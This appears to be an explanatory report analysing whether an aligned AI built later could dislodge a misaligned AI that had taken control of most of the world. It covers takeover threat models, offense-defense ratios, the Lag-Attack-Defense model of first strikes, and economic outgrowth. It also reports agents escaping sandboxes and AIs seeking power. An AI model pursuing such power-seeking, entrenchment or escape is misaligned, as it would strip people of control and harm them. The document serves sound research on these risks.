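# Whether a later aligned AI could dislodge an entrenched misaligned AI

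## What would it mean to dislodge an entrenched misaligned AI?

An entrenched misaligned AI is a hypothetical AI whose goals conflict with those of the people it should serve, and which has taken control of most of the world's resources and can hold on to them. Writers on AI safety have put far more effort into how such a takeover could happen, and how to prevent one, than into its aftermath. One question about the aftermath is whether, if people later built a second AI that did pursue what they wanted, it could push the first one out or keep some part of the world beyond its reach.

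### The terms

Alignment is a relation between an AI and a particular party. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. Neither term describes how powerful the system is. An AI that faithfully serves one government is aligned with that government only, and people elsewhere might have mixed feelings about it displacing a misaligned AI.

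Many misaligned AI systems would not threaten anyone's control of the world. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith identifies the dangerous ones as those that try to gain and keep power over people, because power helps with a very wide range of goals. He contrasts them with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid being cleaned up.

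The incumbent is the misaligned AI that already controls most resources and defends its control. The challenger is the aligned AI, or coalition of AIs, that appears later and contests that control.

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Carlsmith quotes this definition in a later essay on when AIs would seek power. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may require much more than destroying it, since a ruler may also need to be safe from future attacks.

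Being able to win once is different from being able to stay dominant. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* offers the early Cold War as a close analogue. From the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers argued for a preventive war. Eisenhower recoiled at the expected death toll, the Soviet Union built its own bombers and then missiles, and the opportunity shrank. Pimpale therefore proposes a stricter test, that the leader must be able, and plausibly willing, to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own.

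That test is close to a definition of entrenchment. An incumbent is entrenched if it can keep control against existing and foreseeable rivals, which takes more than being ahead of them. This definition awkwardly implies that, as far as anyone can foresee, no rival will dislodge an entrenched AI. It is still an open question whether an incumbent with most of the world's resources would be entrenched, and for how long.

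*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) had already described the extreme case. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside. Bostrom thought a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies developed far enough. He also listed what ordinarily limits the damage when a single state goes bad. Competitors overtake or invade it, some of its people leave, foreign technology seeps in, and better-run neighbors give reformers a model. None of these correctives would work in a bad singleton. A challenger is in effect trying to restore one of them, and it matters a great deal which still work when the ruling power holds most of the world but not quite all of it.

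### Four ways the contest could end

Removal is the hardest outcome to achieve. The challenger has to take away the incumbent's control over resources and prevent its return. Because an AI is a program that can copy itself, the challenger must find the copies as well as capture the data centers, which requires attacking successfully nearly everywhere.

Holding a protected territory requires much less. The challenger only has to make its own region or network too difficult to be worth taking. If it succeeded, the incumbent would no longer be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, since he doesn't count even a world government as one if there are independent space colonies within reach of Earth. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* raises the possibility that, in the very long run, defense beats attack indefinitely, so that whoever starts out with a star system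 could keep it for good. A small aligned enclave would be secure in such a world, but the incumbent would be just as secure in everything else it held.

An agreed share is control of part of the world's resources, gained through a settlement rather than conquest. Even a challenger that couldn't win a war could get one if it could make war damaging enough for the incumbent, though both sides would need some reason to trust the terms.

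The remaining possibility is that the incumbent destroys the challenger. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the first sufficiently powerful AI would have reason to attack every potential rival as soon as it could, because any rival might one day block its plans. If they are right, a challenger without defenses or a good hiding place when the incumbent strikes would not survive to negotiate.

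The value of the two intermediate outcomes is a matter of judgment. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that one new AI in ten turns out to be aligned. If a single AI defeats all the others, humanity has a one in ten chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them are advocates for humanity, and these can join coalitions much as small states do. They tentatively prefer the second scenario, but worry that a long war among AIs could kill human bystanders. Removing an entrenched AI carries the same risk, and an aligned challenger that drove out the incumbent but killed most people in the process would have failed by its own standard.

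### Attack, defense and the odds

The answer to "Could it win?" therefore differs for each ending, and much of the difference comes from the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed relative to what the defender must spend to stop it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, quote an illustration by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones: if a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in defense, the balance is 3:1.

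Suppose that figure held between an incumbent and a challenger, and that the incumbent had twice the challenger's usable resources. The incumbent would need three times the challenger's resources to overrun it, so the challenger would survive. To remove the incumbent, the challenger would need six times what it has. If the incumbent had ten times the challenger's resources, the challenger could not survive. If an attacker instead needed only a third of what the defender spends, and the incumbent were still twice as strong, each side could destroy the other and the outcome would depend on who struck first. So when attack takes fewer resources than defense, a weak challenger can be more likely both to remove the incumbent and to be attacked by it.

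No single ratio describes a real conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe define the balance relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so between the same two AIs, attack could take few resources in software and a ruinous amount on the ground. The ratio can also change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border does little because the attacker can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical example is the Maginot Line, French fortifications that did not extend along the Belgian border, a gap that Germany's successful war plan exploited. They think the defense would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had had double the resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that new tools also shift the balance, sometimes unpredictably. For example, software that finds vulnerabilities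 (flaws an attacker can use) helps both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them.

The balance describes how much effort success takes. A contest success function, a more general tool from economics, turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. More effort raises a side's chance but doesn't guarantee that it wins. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, mention its use for subjects as different as sports and armed conflict. Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the result can also represent a share of the prize, which suits a contest that might leave both sides with something.

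Hirshleifer compared two versions of the rule. If success depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent who commits anything. If success depends on the difference between their efforts, a side that commits nothing still keeps a little, because even an unopposed victor struggles to find and extract all the spoils. He thought the ratio version fitted near-ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield and full information, and the difference version fitted wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors. An incumbent with good surveillance and machines that do not tire would push the contest toward the ratio version, where a side that gives up keeps nothing.

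### Where a challenger would come from, and what it would face

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that another AI project would survive the takeover. He argues that unless AI development is already very centralized, other projects' systems will also be improving rapidly, and that nobody knows how large an advantage a superintelligence would have over many fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better than humans. He still finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage if capabilities escalated very quickly.

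A state or region outside the incumbent's control could also build a challenger. That challenger would start with territory, industry and perhaps an army, but the incumbent would know where to find it. Secrecy protects a hidden effort only while it stays small, and a small effort has little computing power with which to catch up.

The last candidate is a faction among the incumbent's own systems. An incumbent might consist of millions of copies and many different models, and Carlsmith observes that even copies of one model might not be on the same side, since each might want power for itself. But he also notes that copies of one model are highly correlated in their alignment, so rebels among them would probably be misaligned too, and their victory would replace one misaligned ruler with another. Systems that the incumbent had absorbed from a developer with notably different training methods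 would be better candidates. Outside challengers might also be misaligned. In one of Carlsmith's scenarios, people turn to company B's AI to help stop company A's, and company B's AI then goes rogue too. This report's question assumes that somebody has solved the alignment problem for at least one powerful system in a world where somebody else failed to.

The incumbent has a head start against any of these. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that a typical military decision weighs the two sides' strength at a single moment, whereas the first AI can start deploying its resources early, possibly before its opponent exists. It also has most of the world's compute, energy and industry, which it can use to harden its systems and watch for new projects. Bostrom expected a leader of this kind to use its superiority to prevent others from catching up, especially in the technologies that matter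 for its security.

Scruples would put an aligned challenger at a further disadvantage. Pimpale imagines an engineered disease that kills 99 percent of people and spares a chosen few, which a terrorist group might accept as a route to power but a democracy could not. A misaligned AI with no stake in human survival could keep such weapons available, while an aligned challenger would have to give them up and might have to devote substantial resources to protecting people from them.

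The incumbent faces limits too. Pimpale collects the usual objections to a decisive advantage: new weapons need energy and slow physical experiments as well as intelligence, victims may retaliate, and secrets leak. These objections are strongest before a takeover. An incumbent that already holds most of the world has industry for its experiments and fewer enemies to retaliate, although leaks could still help a challenger.

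### What counts as evidence

No AI is entrenched today. Humans and their institutions still control the world's land, industry and armed forces, and the incidents so far have been on a far smaller scale. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes a summer in which runaway bots reached the internet and, in at least one instance, coordinated there. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) uses the 2026 attack by a swarm of agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to classify such incidents. He writes that AIs have broken into other people's systems and out of their own confinement, but that full escape and the infiltration of an organization from inside remain hypothetical.

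Agents evaded their software sandboxes in three major cases, but none of these cases shows an AI holding territory or fighting off a rival. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that obscures what went wrong. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, so there may be other incidents that no one has detected.

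Evidence from laboratory tests is also limited. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of traits that would matter for loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, in systems available up to mid-2025, before the incidents of 2026. They judged the case "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The two studies of autonomous replication gave conflicting results. No study rated highly for how well its findings would carry over to real deployment. For the most dangerous traits, they suspect no study could responsibly earn a high rating, because a fully realistic test would itself be dangerous.

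Hacking contests come closer to a real struggle, because AI agents attack and defend the same machines at the same time. Their results depend heavily on the scoring. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compared how often attackers gained a first foothold with how often defenders succeeded under strict rules, such as keeping the service running, and found no statistically significant difference. That counts against the common belief that attackers always have the edge. But both sides worked on the same targets under identical conditions, without the slow patching common in real organizations such as hospitals, and no incumbent would grant a challenger such terms. Board and video games are even less realistic, since neither player can change the rules or seize the other's computer.

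Past struggles for control were between humans, who die, change their minds and pass secrets to the other side. Soviet spies helped shorten the American atomic monopoly, and Eisenhower's horror at the likely deaths helped keep the United States from using its nuclear advantage. Similar leaks and restraint may not occur under an AI that watches everything and does not care about deaths. Formal models don't depend on human character, but their conclusions depend on the modeler's assumptions. In Hirshleifer's models, for example, two rivals can never settle into a peace in which neither spends anything on fighting if success depends on the ratio of their efforts, but they can if it depends on the difference.

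## How long a head start would shut out later AIs?

A head start helps the first AI only if that AI can disable its rivals before they can protect themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built the Lag-Attack-Defense model to work out when that happens. The model describes the original struggle for control between a leader and a latecomer, before either is entrenched.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

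The model has four durations. Takeoff (T) lasts from when an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defense. The lag (L) is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the latecomer's. A is the time it takes to prepare and launch an attack, meaning any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defense in place. D is the time it takes to put up a defense.

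Start the clock when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can attack at time T + A. The latecomer starts L later, and needs T for its own takeoff and D for its defense, so it is safe from time L + T + D. The leader ends up alone if its attack comes first:

T + A < L + T + D

T is on both sides because the model gives both AIs the same takeoff time. Subtracting it leaves

A < L + D

A takeoff of one week and a takeoff of ten years therefore give the same result if the other three durations stay the same. The condition can also be written as L > A − D, which means the head start must be longer than the extra time an attack takes compared with a defense. If defending takes at least as long as attacking, any head start is enough.

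A given lag also matters more when attack and defense are both faster. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, attack takes 100 units of time, defense takes 50 and the lag is 51. The leader wins because its attack is finished at 100 and the latecomer's defense would not be ready until 101. If scarce resources add 50 percent to both times, attack takes 150 and defense 75. With the same lag, the latecomer's defense is ready at 126, so it is safe. Abundant computing power would have the opposite effect and help the leader.

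Bostrom argued that the shape of takeoff matters too. Suppose takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach the "crossover", after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month lead is then superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of takeoff changes none of L, A or D, so it can't change the outcome. They concede that this depends on their treating every attack as certain to succeed or certain to fail. If the odds of success depended on relative capability, the shape of takeoff would matter. Bostrom's view seems more realistic, since a superintelligent attacker would presumably also plan its attack faster.

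### Putting numbers in

Nobody knows the values of L, A and D, so the model has to use probabilities. One method treats the three as independent and normally distributed. If X = L + D − A, the leader ends up alone when X is above zero. The average of X is the average of L plus the average of D minus the average of A. Its variance is the sum of the three variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations.

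Suppose the lag averages 60 days with a standard deviation of 3 days, and attack and defense average 6 and 3 days, each with a standard deviation of 1 day. Then X averages 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 days. Its variance is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, so its standard deviation is about 3.3 days. Zero is about 17 standard deviations below the average, so a single survivor is practically certain.

Now suppose the lag averages 15 (standard deviation 3), attack 30 (3) and defense 3 (1). X then averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. The leader ends up alone only if X is at least about 2.75 standard deviations above its average, which has a probability of about 0.003.

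The second result looks more precise than it should, because it assumes we know to within a few days how long a superintelligent attack takes. Tripling all three standard deviations would raise the leader's chance from 0.3 percent to about 18 percent.

The other method only requires guessing the order of the lag, the attack time and the defense time from shortest to longest. There are six possible orderings. In four of them, the lag or the defense time alone is longer than the attack time, so their sum is too and the leader wins. In the other two, the attack time is longest, and the ordering alone doesn't determine who wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give example probabilities for someone who expects the lag to last months, attack and defense to take days, and defense to take about half as long as attack.

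| Ordering, longest first | Example probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defense | 0.70 | Leader alone |
| Lag, defense, attack | 0.20 | Leader alone |
| Defense, attack, lag | 0.01 | Leader alone |
| Defense, lag, attack | 0.01 | Leader alone |
| Attack, lag, defense | 0.04 | Depends on the sizes |
| Attack, defense, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the sizes |

The four settled orderings add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound because the leader can also win when attack takes longest. If attack takes 10, the leader wins by one when the lag is 6 and defense takes 5, but loses when the lag is 4 and defense takes 3. Nearly all of the 0.92 comes from the assumption that the lag lasts months and an attack takes days, so it is not a forecast. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case, based on cybersecurity research, that attack is quicker than defense, but they note that this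 may reverse as both sides spend more.

### Testing the assumptions

Equal takeoff times simplify the calculation but are unlikely. If the latecomer's takeoff takes longer than the leader's, the difference adds to the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", meaning that the constraints of alignment might make a system slightly less capable. In the 15-30-3 example, the latecomer is safe 18 days after the leader's takeoff ends and the attack comes 12 days later, so an aligned latecomer whose takeoff took 13 days longer would be too late. Copying the leader's methods could instead shorten the latecomer's takeoff.

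The model also assumes that the leader knows about its rival. The leader starts preparing its attack as soon as its own takeoff ends, even if it hasn't found the latecomer or the latecomer doesn't exist yet. Suppose instead that it can't start preparing until it discovers the latecomer, some time H after the latecomer's takeoff begins. The attack then comes at L + H + A and the defense is ready at L + T + D, so the lag cancels out and the leader wins if H + A < T + D. A head start would help only indirectly, by giving the leader time to build better surveillance (a shorter H) or prepare weapons in advance (a shorter A). An entrenched incumbent might have had years to do both. A quick takeoff, which made no difference in the original model, would protect the latecomer.

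*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which AI firms see their rivals' internal capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rivals respond. A challenger that could hide its progress from an incumbent would benefit in the same way.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that two AIs will both be more cautious if neither is sure which is ahead, because an AI that attacks when it is behind may leave itself undefended against a stronger opponent. Having many rivals also makes a single winner less likely, since the leader must beat each of them and may have to divide its resources. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of beating each of ten rivals, its chance of beating them all would be about 35 percent. But rivals with similar designs may share weaknesses and be defeated together, so a varied coalition would be safer than ten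 copies of one system.

The model's hardest assumption to accept is that a defense, once completed, works for good. The model has a single round, and a completed defense stops every attack from any source. If each attack on a defended latecomer had even a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attacks would succeed is about 64 percent. So a latecomer that completed its defense in time might be safe only temporarily, unless it could keep improving. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that cybersecurity shaped their picture of attack and defense, and that the model doesn't naturally describe a conventional war. It therefore fits a fight over software much better than one over factories and territory.

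The leader also does not have to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that when AIs weigh costs and benefits, attackers should almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as lost trade or retaliation. An incumbent that already controls most resources would have less to fear from either penalty.

The paper seems to have remained a draft. The Center for AI Safety's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* page, which covers the fellowship that produced the paper, lists no journal for it but does list one for another paper by the same pair. Goldstein (2025) has since written about war between AI and humanity, but uses a bargaining model instead.

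### When the newcomer has to attack

An aligned AI built after a takeover faces a different problem, because surviving would not remove the incumbent. It has to attack. In the model, its attack comes at L + T + A, while the incumbent's defense is ready at T + D. The challenger wins only if

L + A < D

The lag now adds to the time the latecomer needs to attack, instead of the time it needs to defend itself. The latecomer has no chance in either numerical example. With a lag of 60, it would need 66 days to attack an incumbent that can defend itself in 3. With a lag of 15, it would need 45 days.

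If a latecomer attacks and defends exactly as fast as the incumbent, it cannot both survive and win. It survives an attack only if attacking takes longer than defending by more than the lag, and it wins only if defending takes longer than attacking by more than the lag. To do both, it would need to be faster than the incumbent at attacking or defending, despite starting later.

An incumbent that has been in control for years has presumably completed its defense, and in a one-round model the challenger can't win after that. But defense may never be complete. Each new method of attack could start a new race, which the challenger would win if it could use the method before the incumbent noticed and adapted. The head start would still matter, because the incumbent has had longer to discover the same methods. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect a latecomer to hesitate, since the leader might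 strike while the latecomer was preparing.

### Would a lead of months be enough?

The model doesn't include an estimate of the lead needed in practice. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to derive one from history. In a soft takeoff, progress is gradual and spread among many projects, which many people thought would keep any one of them from pulling far ahead.

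Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. He guessed, for example, that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance against the whole world of 1910. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was during the Industrial Revolution, 30 years of progress would take 0.3 to 3 years, and a lead of that length could be decisive.

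Kokotajlo thought a project could get that far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined, because it would use all the public discoveries and keep its own discoveries secret. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would still be involved. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did. He put the chance of a project gaining a decisive strategic advantage this way at 30 percent or more.

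Kokotajlo's argument contains an arithmetic slip. He imagines a lead that narrows to six months and equates it with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times that speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, so the lead reaches his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

A few months later he found a more serious problem and withdrew the argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with 100 secret ideas is five years ahead of rivals who discover 20 ideas a year, but only six months ahead if they discover 200 a year. Leads in time therefore shrink as research speeds up, unless the leader's stock of secrets grows just as fast, which is unlikely if most new ideas are public. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a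 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

He still thought a soft takeoff could produce a decisive advantage, and that this was probably more likely than in past technological revolutions. But he now thought that widely distributed progress would work strongly against it. When a reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he agreed that it might. If so, some of the original worry would return.

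His correction is less encouraging for a challenger that appears after a takeover. The force he described comes from public research, which helps the follower advance along with the leader. An incumbent that controlled most of the world's research could keep nearly all of it secret.

Later writers have mostly doubted that a small lead would be enough. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that rivals would probably find ways to resist while the leader was still turning its lead into power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that perhaps no single step in capability would confer a decisive advantage. If AI progresses through numbered levels, a level 30 system might dominate a level 15 system but not a level 29 one. They add that a large gap would be hard to open, because competitors can steal a model, train their own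 on its outputs or sabotage the leader's data centers. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) finds that early leads can fade or compound, depending on economic feedback.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, from the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped. In Gan's illustrative calibration, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, which run out as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Both catch-up times assume that the leader has paused, but an incumbent with most of the world's compute has no reason to pause unless it worries that its own successor would have different goals.

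### Does the first to attack win?

Striking first might make a short lead decisive even if the lead isn't decisive by itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to show that states would race to deploy advanced AI even at the risk of catastrophe, because the catastrophe would hit everyone regardless of who caused it, while whoever came second would have no control. That explains why someone might strike early, but the model assumes that the winner takes almost the entire prize, so it is not evidence that a first strike would succeed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is doubtful states could eliminate a rival's AI program, since it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work.

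The experimental evidence is thin. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play out simulated nuclear crises, and the aggressor won 56 percent of 21 games. If each game were a coin flip, the aggressor would do at least that well about a third of the time. The lead also changed hands in 17 of the games, which gives little reason to think an early advantage decides the outcome.

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* makes the boldest version of the claim, arguing that once many people control AIs that can improve themselves, the first to attack probably wins. An attacker could hide, improve its AI in secret factories underground or even away from Earth, and strike when ready. Setting off explosions by surprise is easier than stopping them. Herd worries that the most ruthless party would tend to move first. He admits that the nuclear powers have so far avoided this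 outcome, but there are only nine of them.

A reader objected that if the attacker cannot stop people from building new AIs afterwards, one of those could displace it. If it can stop them, then a single act can prevent the spread of rival AIs, though Herd had supposed that would be too difficult for the first project to attempt. Herd answered that such an act could succeed and still be very difficult or bloody. So even on his view, a successful first strike defeats only the AIs that exist at the time. To stay in control, the winner must also find or prevent every later challenger.

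## Do early economic leads grow or shrink?

A leader could also win without a first strike. If its economy keeps growing faster than everyone else's, it can wait until its rivals are too small to matter. Whether that happens depends on what determines how fast each economy grows.

### Two growth laws

Suppose two economies both double every d months, and the follower reaches each level of output L months after the leader did. The leader doubles L/d times in that period, so it is always larger by a factor of

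2^(L/d)

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimates that national economies have recently doubled roughly every 30 years. At that pace, an economy one year ahead of another is about 2 percent larger. If output doubled every month, it would be 4,096 times larger. In both cases, the leader's proportional lead stays constant for as long as the growth lasts.

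That is exponential growth. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the starting output, t is time, and k measures how strongly size speeds up growth. Output becomes infinite when kY0t reaches 1. No real economy gets to this blow-up point, because something runs out first, but a larger economy is closer to it from the start. If the leader begins with 60 units of output and the follower with 40, and neither trades with the other, they develop like this:

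| Leader's progress to its blow-up point | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 2 |
| 75% | 240 | 80 | 3 |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 6 |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 51 |

The follower's lag in time stays constant. If the leader's output would blow up in year 10 and the follower's in year 15, the follower reaches every level of output exactly five years after the leader. But the leader's output doubles more and more times in five years, so the ratio between their outputs grows. If attackers need three times the defender's resources, as in Lynn-Jones's illustration, this follower is safe only until the leader is three quarters of the way to its blow-up point.

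There is some historical support for the hyperbolic law. The human economy has, on average, doubled faster as it has grown, according to an essay by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

Whether an early lead grows depends largely on where new technology comes from. If an economy only makes more of the machines it already has, doubling its factories doubles how many new ones it can build in the same time, and growth is exponential. Growth can speed up if a larger economy also does more research and improves its machines sooner. A follower that could copy the improvements would speed up too, and the ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's might stop growing.

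### Could one economy outgrow all the others?

Davidson's argument starts from the hyperbolic law. Once AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn output into more labor, which produces more output. If growth then speeds up with size, the largest economy eventually produces nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions speculative and considers several objections.

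Because countries trade, the relevant comparison is between trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world traded freely among itself, it would be three times as large and would outgrow the United States. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output at the start. Davidson thinks the country that leads in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (Multiplying the ratio of US output to everyone else's by eight would turn 1:3 into 8:3, or 73 percent. A 25 percent share cannot itself rise eightfold.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

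No country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips, for example, takes many steps in many countries, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover some of them. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover the loss in about 19 months. The threat of ending trade might even be enough to win the leader a trade deal that preserved its lead.

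A bloc that outgrew the rest would also set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equals can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could prevent such a split.

The objection he finds most convincing is technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others through trade, copying, theft or reverse engineering. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technology that already existed. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works. Even an announcement can help imitators, as when OpenAI presented its reasoning model o1 with a graph of how performance rose with computing power, which made similar systems much easier to build.

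Commerce would shrink the leader's advantage. American AI would be worth most when combined with factories and workers, and most of those are abroad. AI companies would compete to sell their services to foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany, whose existing plants would then produce the new robots. Each generation of robots would build the next in the same place. The American government could forbid such sales, but that would make its own companies poorer and might lose them business to Chinese ones. Davidson concludes that a leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading, and he is unsure whether anyone would make that effort.

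### When the leader is a single AI

Most of these objections are weaker against a misaligned incumbent. It controls most of the world's resources by definition, so it has already passed the halfway mark that a country would struggle to reach. It might lack some crucial plant or material, but a challenger with a much smaller territory would be missing more of them. And if the incumbent really is one agent, it does not have to worry that half of it will break away. (If it consists of many copies with conflicting aims, it does.)

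The trade objection now applies mainly to the challengers, who lose a lot by staying apart. In the example above, the follower has 100 units when the leader is 90 percent of the way to its blow-up point. If the follower's initial 40 units had been split evenly between two isolated challengers, they would have only about 57 combined by then.

The strongest commercial reason for technology to spread would disappear, because an incumbent AI has no competing companies eager to sell abroad. Davidson similarly expects a single company trying to outgrow the world to be better coordinated than a country, and so better at making only the trades that help it. A challenger could still learn through spying, hacking and captured machines, and Davidson thinks it unrealistic to keep every copy of a physical product out of other countries' hands. The challenger would also start with whatever people knew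 before the takeover, but it would have to steal or rediscover later advances, many of which a country in today's economy could buy.

### How fast could machines build more machines?

The faster industry can double, the larger the advantage from a given head start. The most detailed estimates of doubling times are in Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Today's economies consume about four fifths of their output and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, because they would have no workers for extra factories. If robots and computers did all the work, an economy could build its own workforce along with its factories.

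Binder estimates the speed from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the highest rate at which the whole system can reproduce itself if it reinvests everything. Binder assumes full automation but otherwise keeps technology as it was in 2017.

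If factories run around the clock except for normal downtime, output doubles in about 1.2 years, after allowing for the cost of robots and computing, construction delays, and more expensive minerals and energy. The price of robots, which Binder assumes is $30,000 each, has little effect on the doubling time. In a simpler version of the calculation, with factories used as intensively as today, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time only from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

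Better methods would speed this up. *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers an automated economy that drops offices and other facilities for human workers, builds cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and revives older production methods that used more labor and less equipment. Binder's central estimate for such an economy is a doubling time of four to eight months. Construction delays limit further gains. In a toy version of the model, an economy that would double in about 10 months with instant construction takes 14 months if each new factory takes half a year to become useful. An economy ten times as productive would double in about one month without the delay, but takes three and a half months with it.

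More advanced technology might allow faster growth. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes thin, short-lived solar panels and estimates that a power system built from them could double in ten days to a month. That limit applies only to the energy supply. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains, could be harder to multiply.

These doubling times give the following ratios between two economies that differ only in when they started:

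| Case | Doubling time | Ratio from a one-year lag | Ratio from a three-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent national economies | 30 years | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Full automation, substantial consumption | 2.2 years | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Full automation, everything reinvested | 1.2 years | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Improved use of known methods, slow end | 8 months | 2.8 | 23 |
| Improved use of known methods, fast end | 4 months | 8 | 512 |
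| Advanced solar power, slow end | 1 month | 4,096 | 69 billion |

The formula stops being useful in the last row. By Binder's figures, covering all the world's land with the advanced panels would supply about 330 times as much power as the world uses now, which is between eight and nine doublings. An incumbent that started with most of today's energy and doubled it every month would run out of land within a year, and once it stopped growing it would no longer pull away. In the middle rows, a one-year lag produces a three-to-one ratio when the doubling time is about seven and a half months, which is within Binder's central range.

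The table also assumes that both sides can grow at full speed from the beginning. Binder's second part, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows that an ordinary economy can't, because it makes too few machines and too little metal. Its energy output, the best single measure of its size, takes about four years to double the first time and roughly half as long the second time. A challenger that began with a conventional economy would have to go through this slow start after the incumbent had finished it. If the incumbent was doubling every 1.2 years, it would grow tenfold while the challenger doubled for the first time.

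Binder's calculations are for a closed economy, which suits an incumbent that doesn't trade, but they use averages that could hide a scarce component. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that leading-edge chips might limit growth, perhaps after the first few doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital needed and that building more plants can make up for long waits, but admitted not having studied the question in detail.

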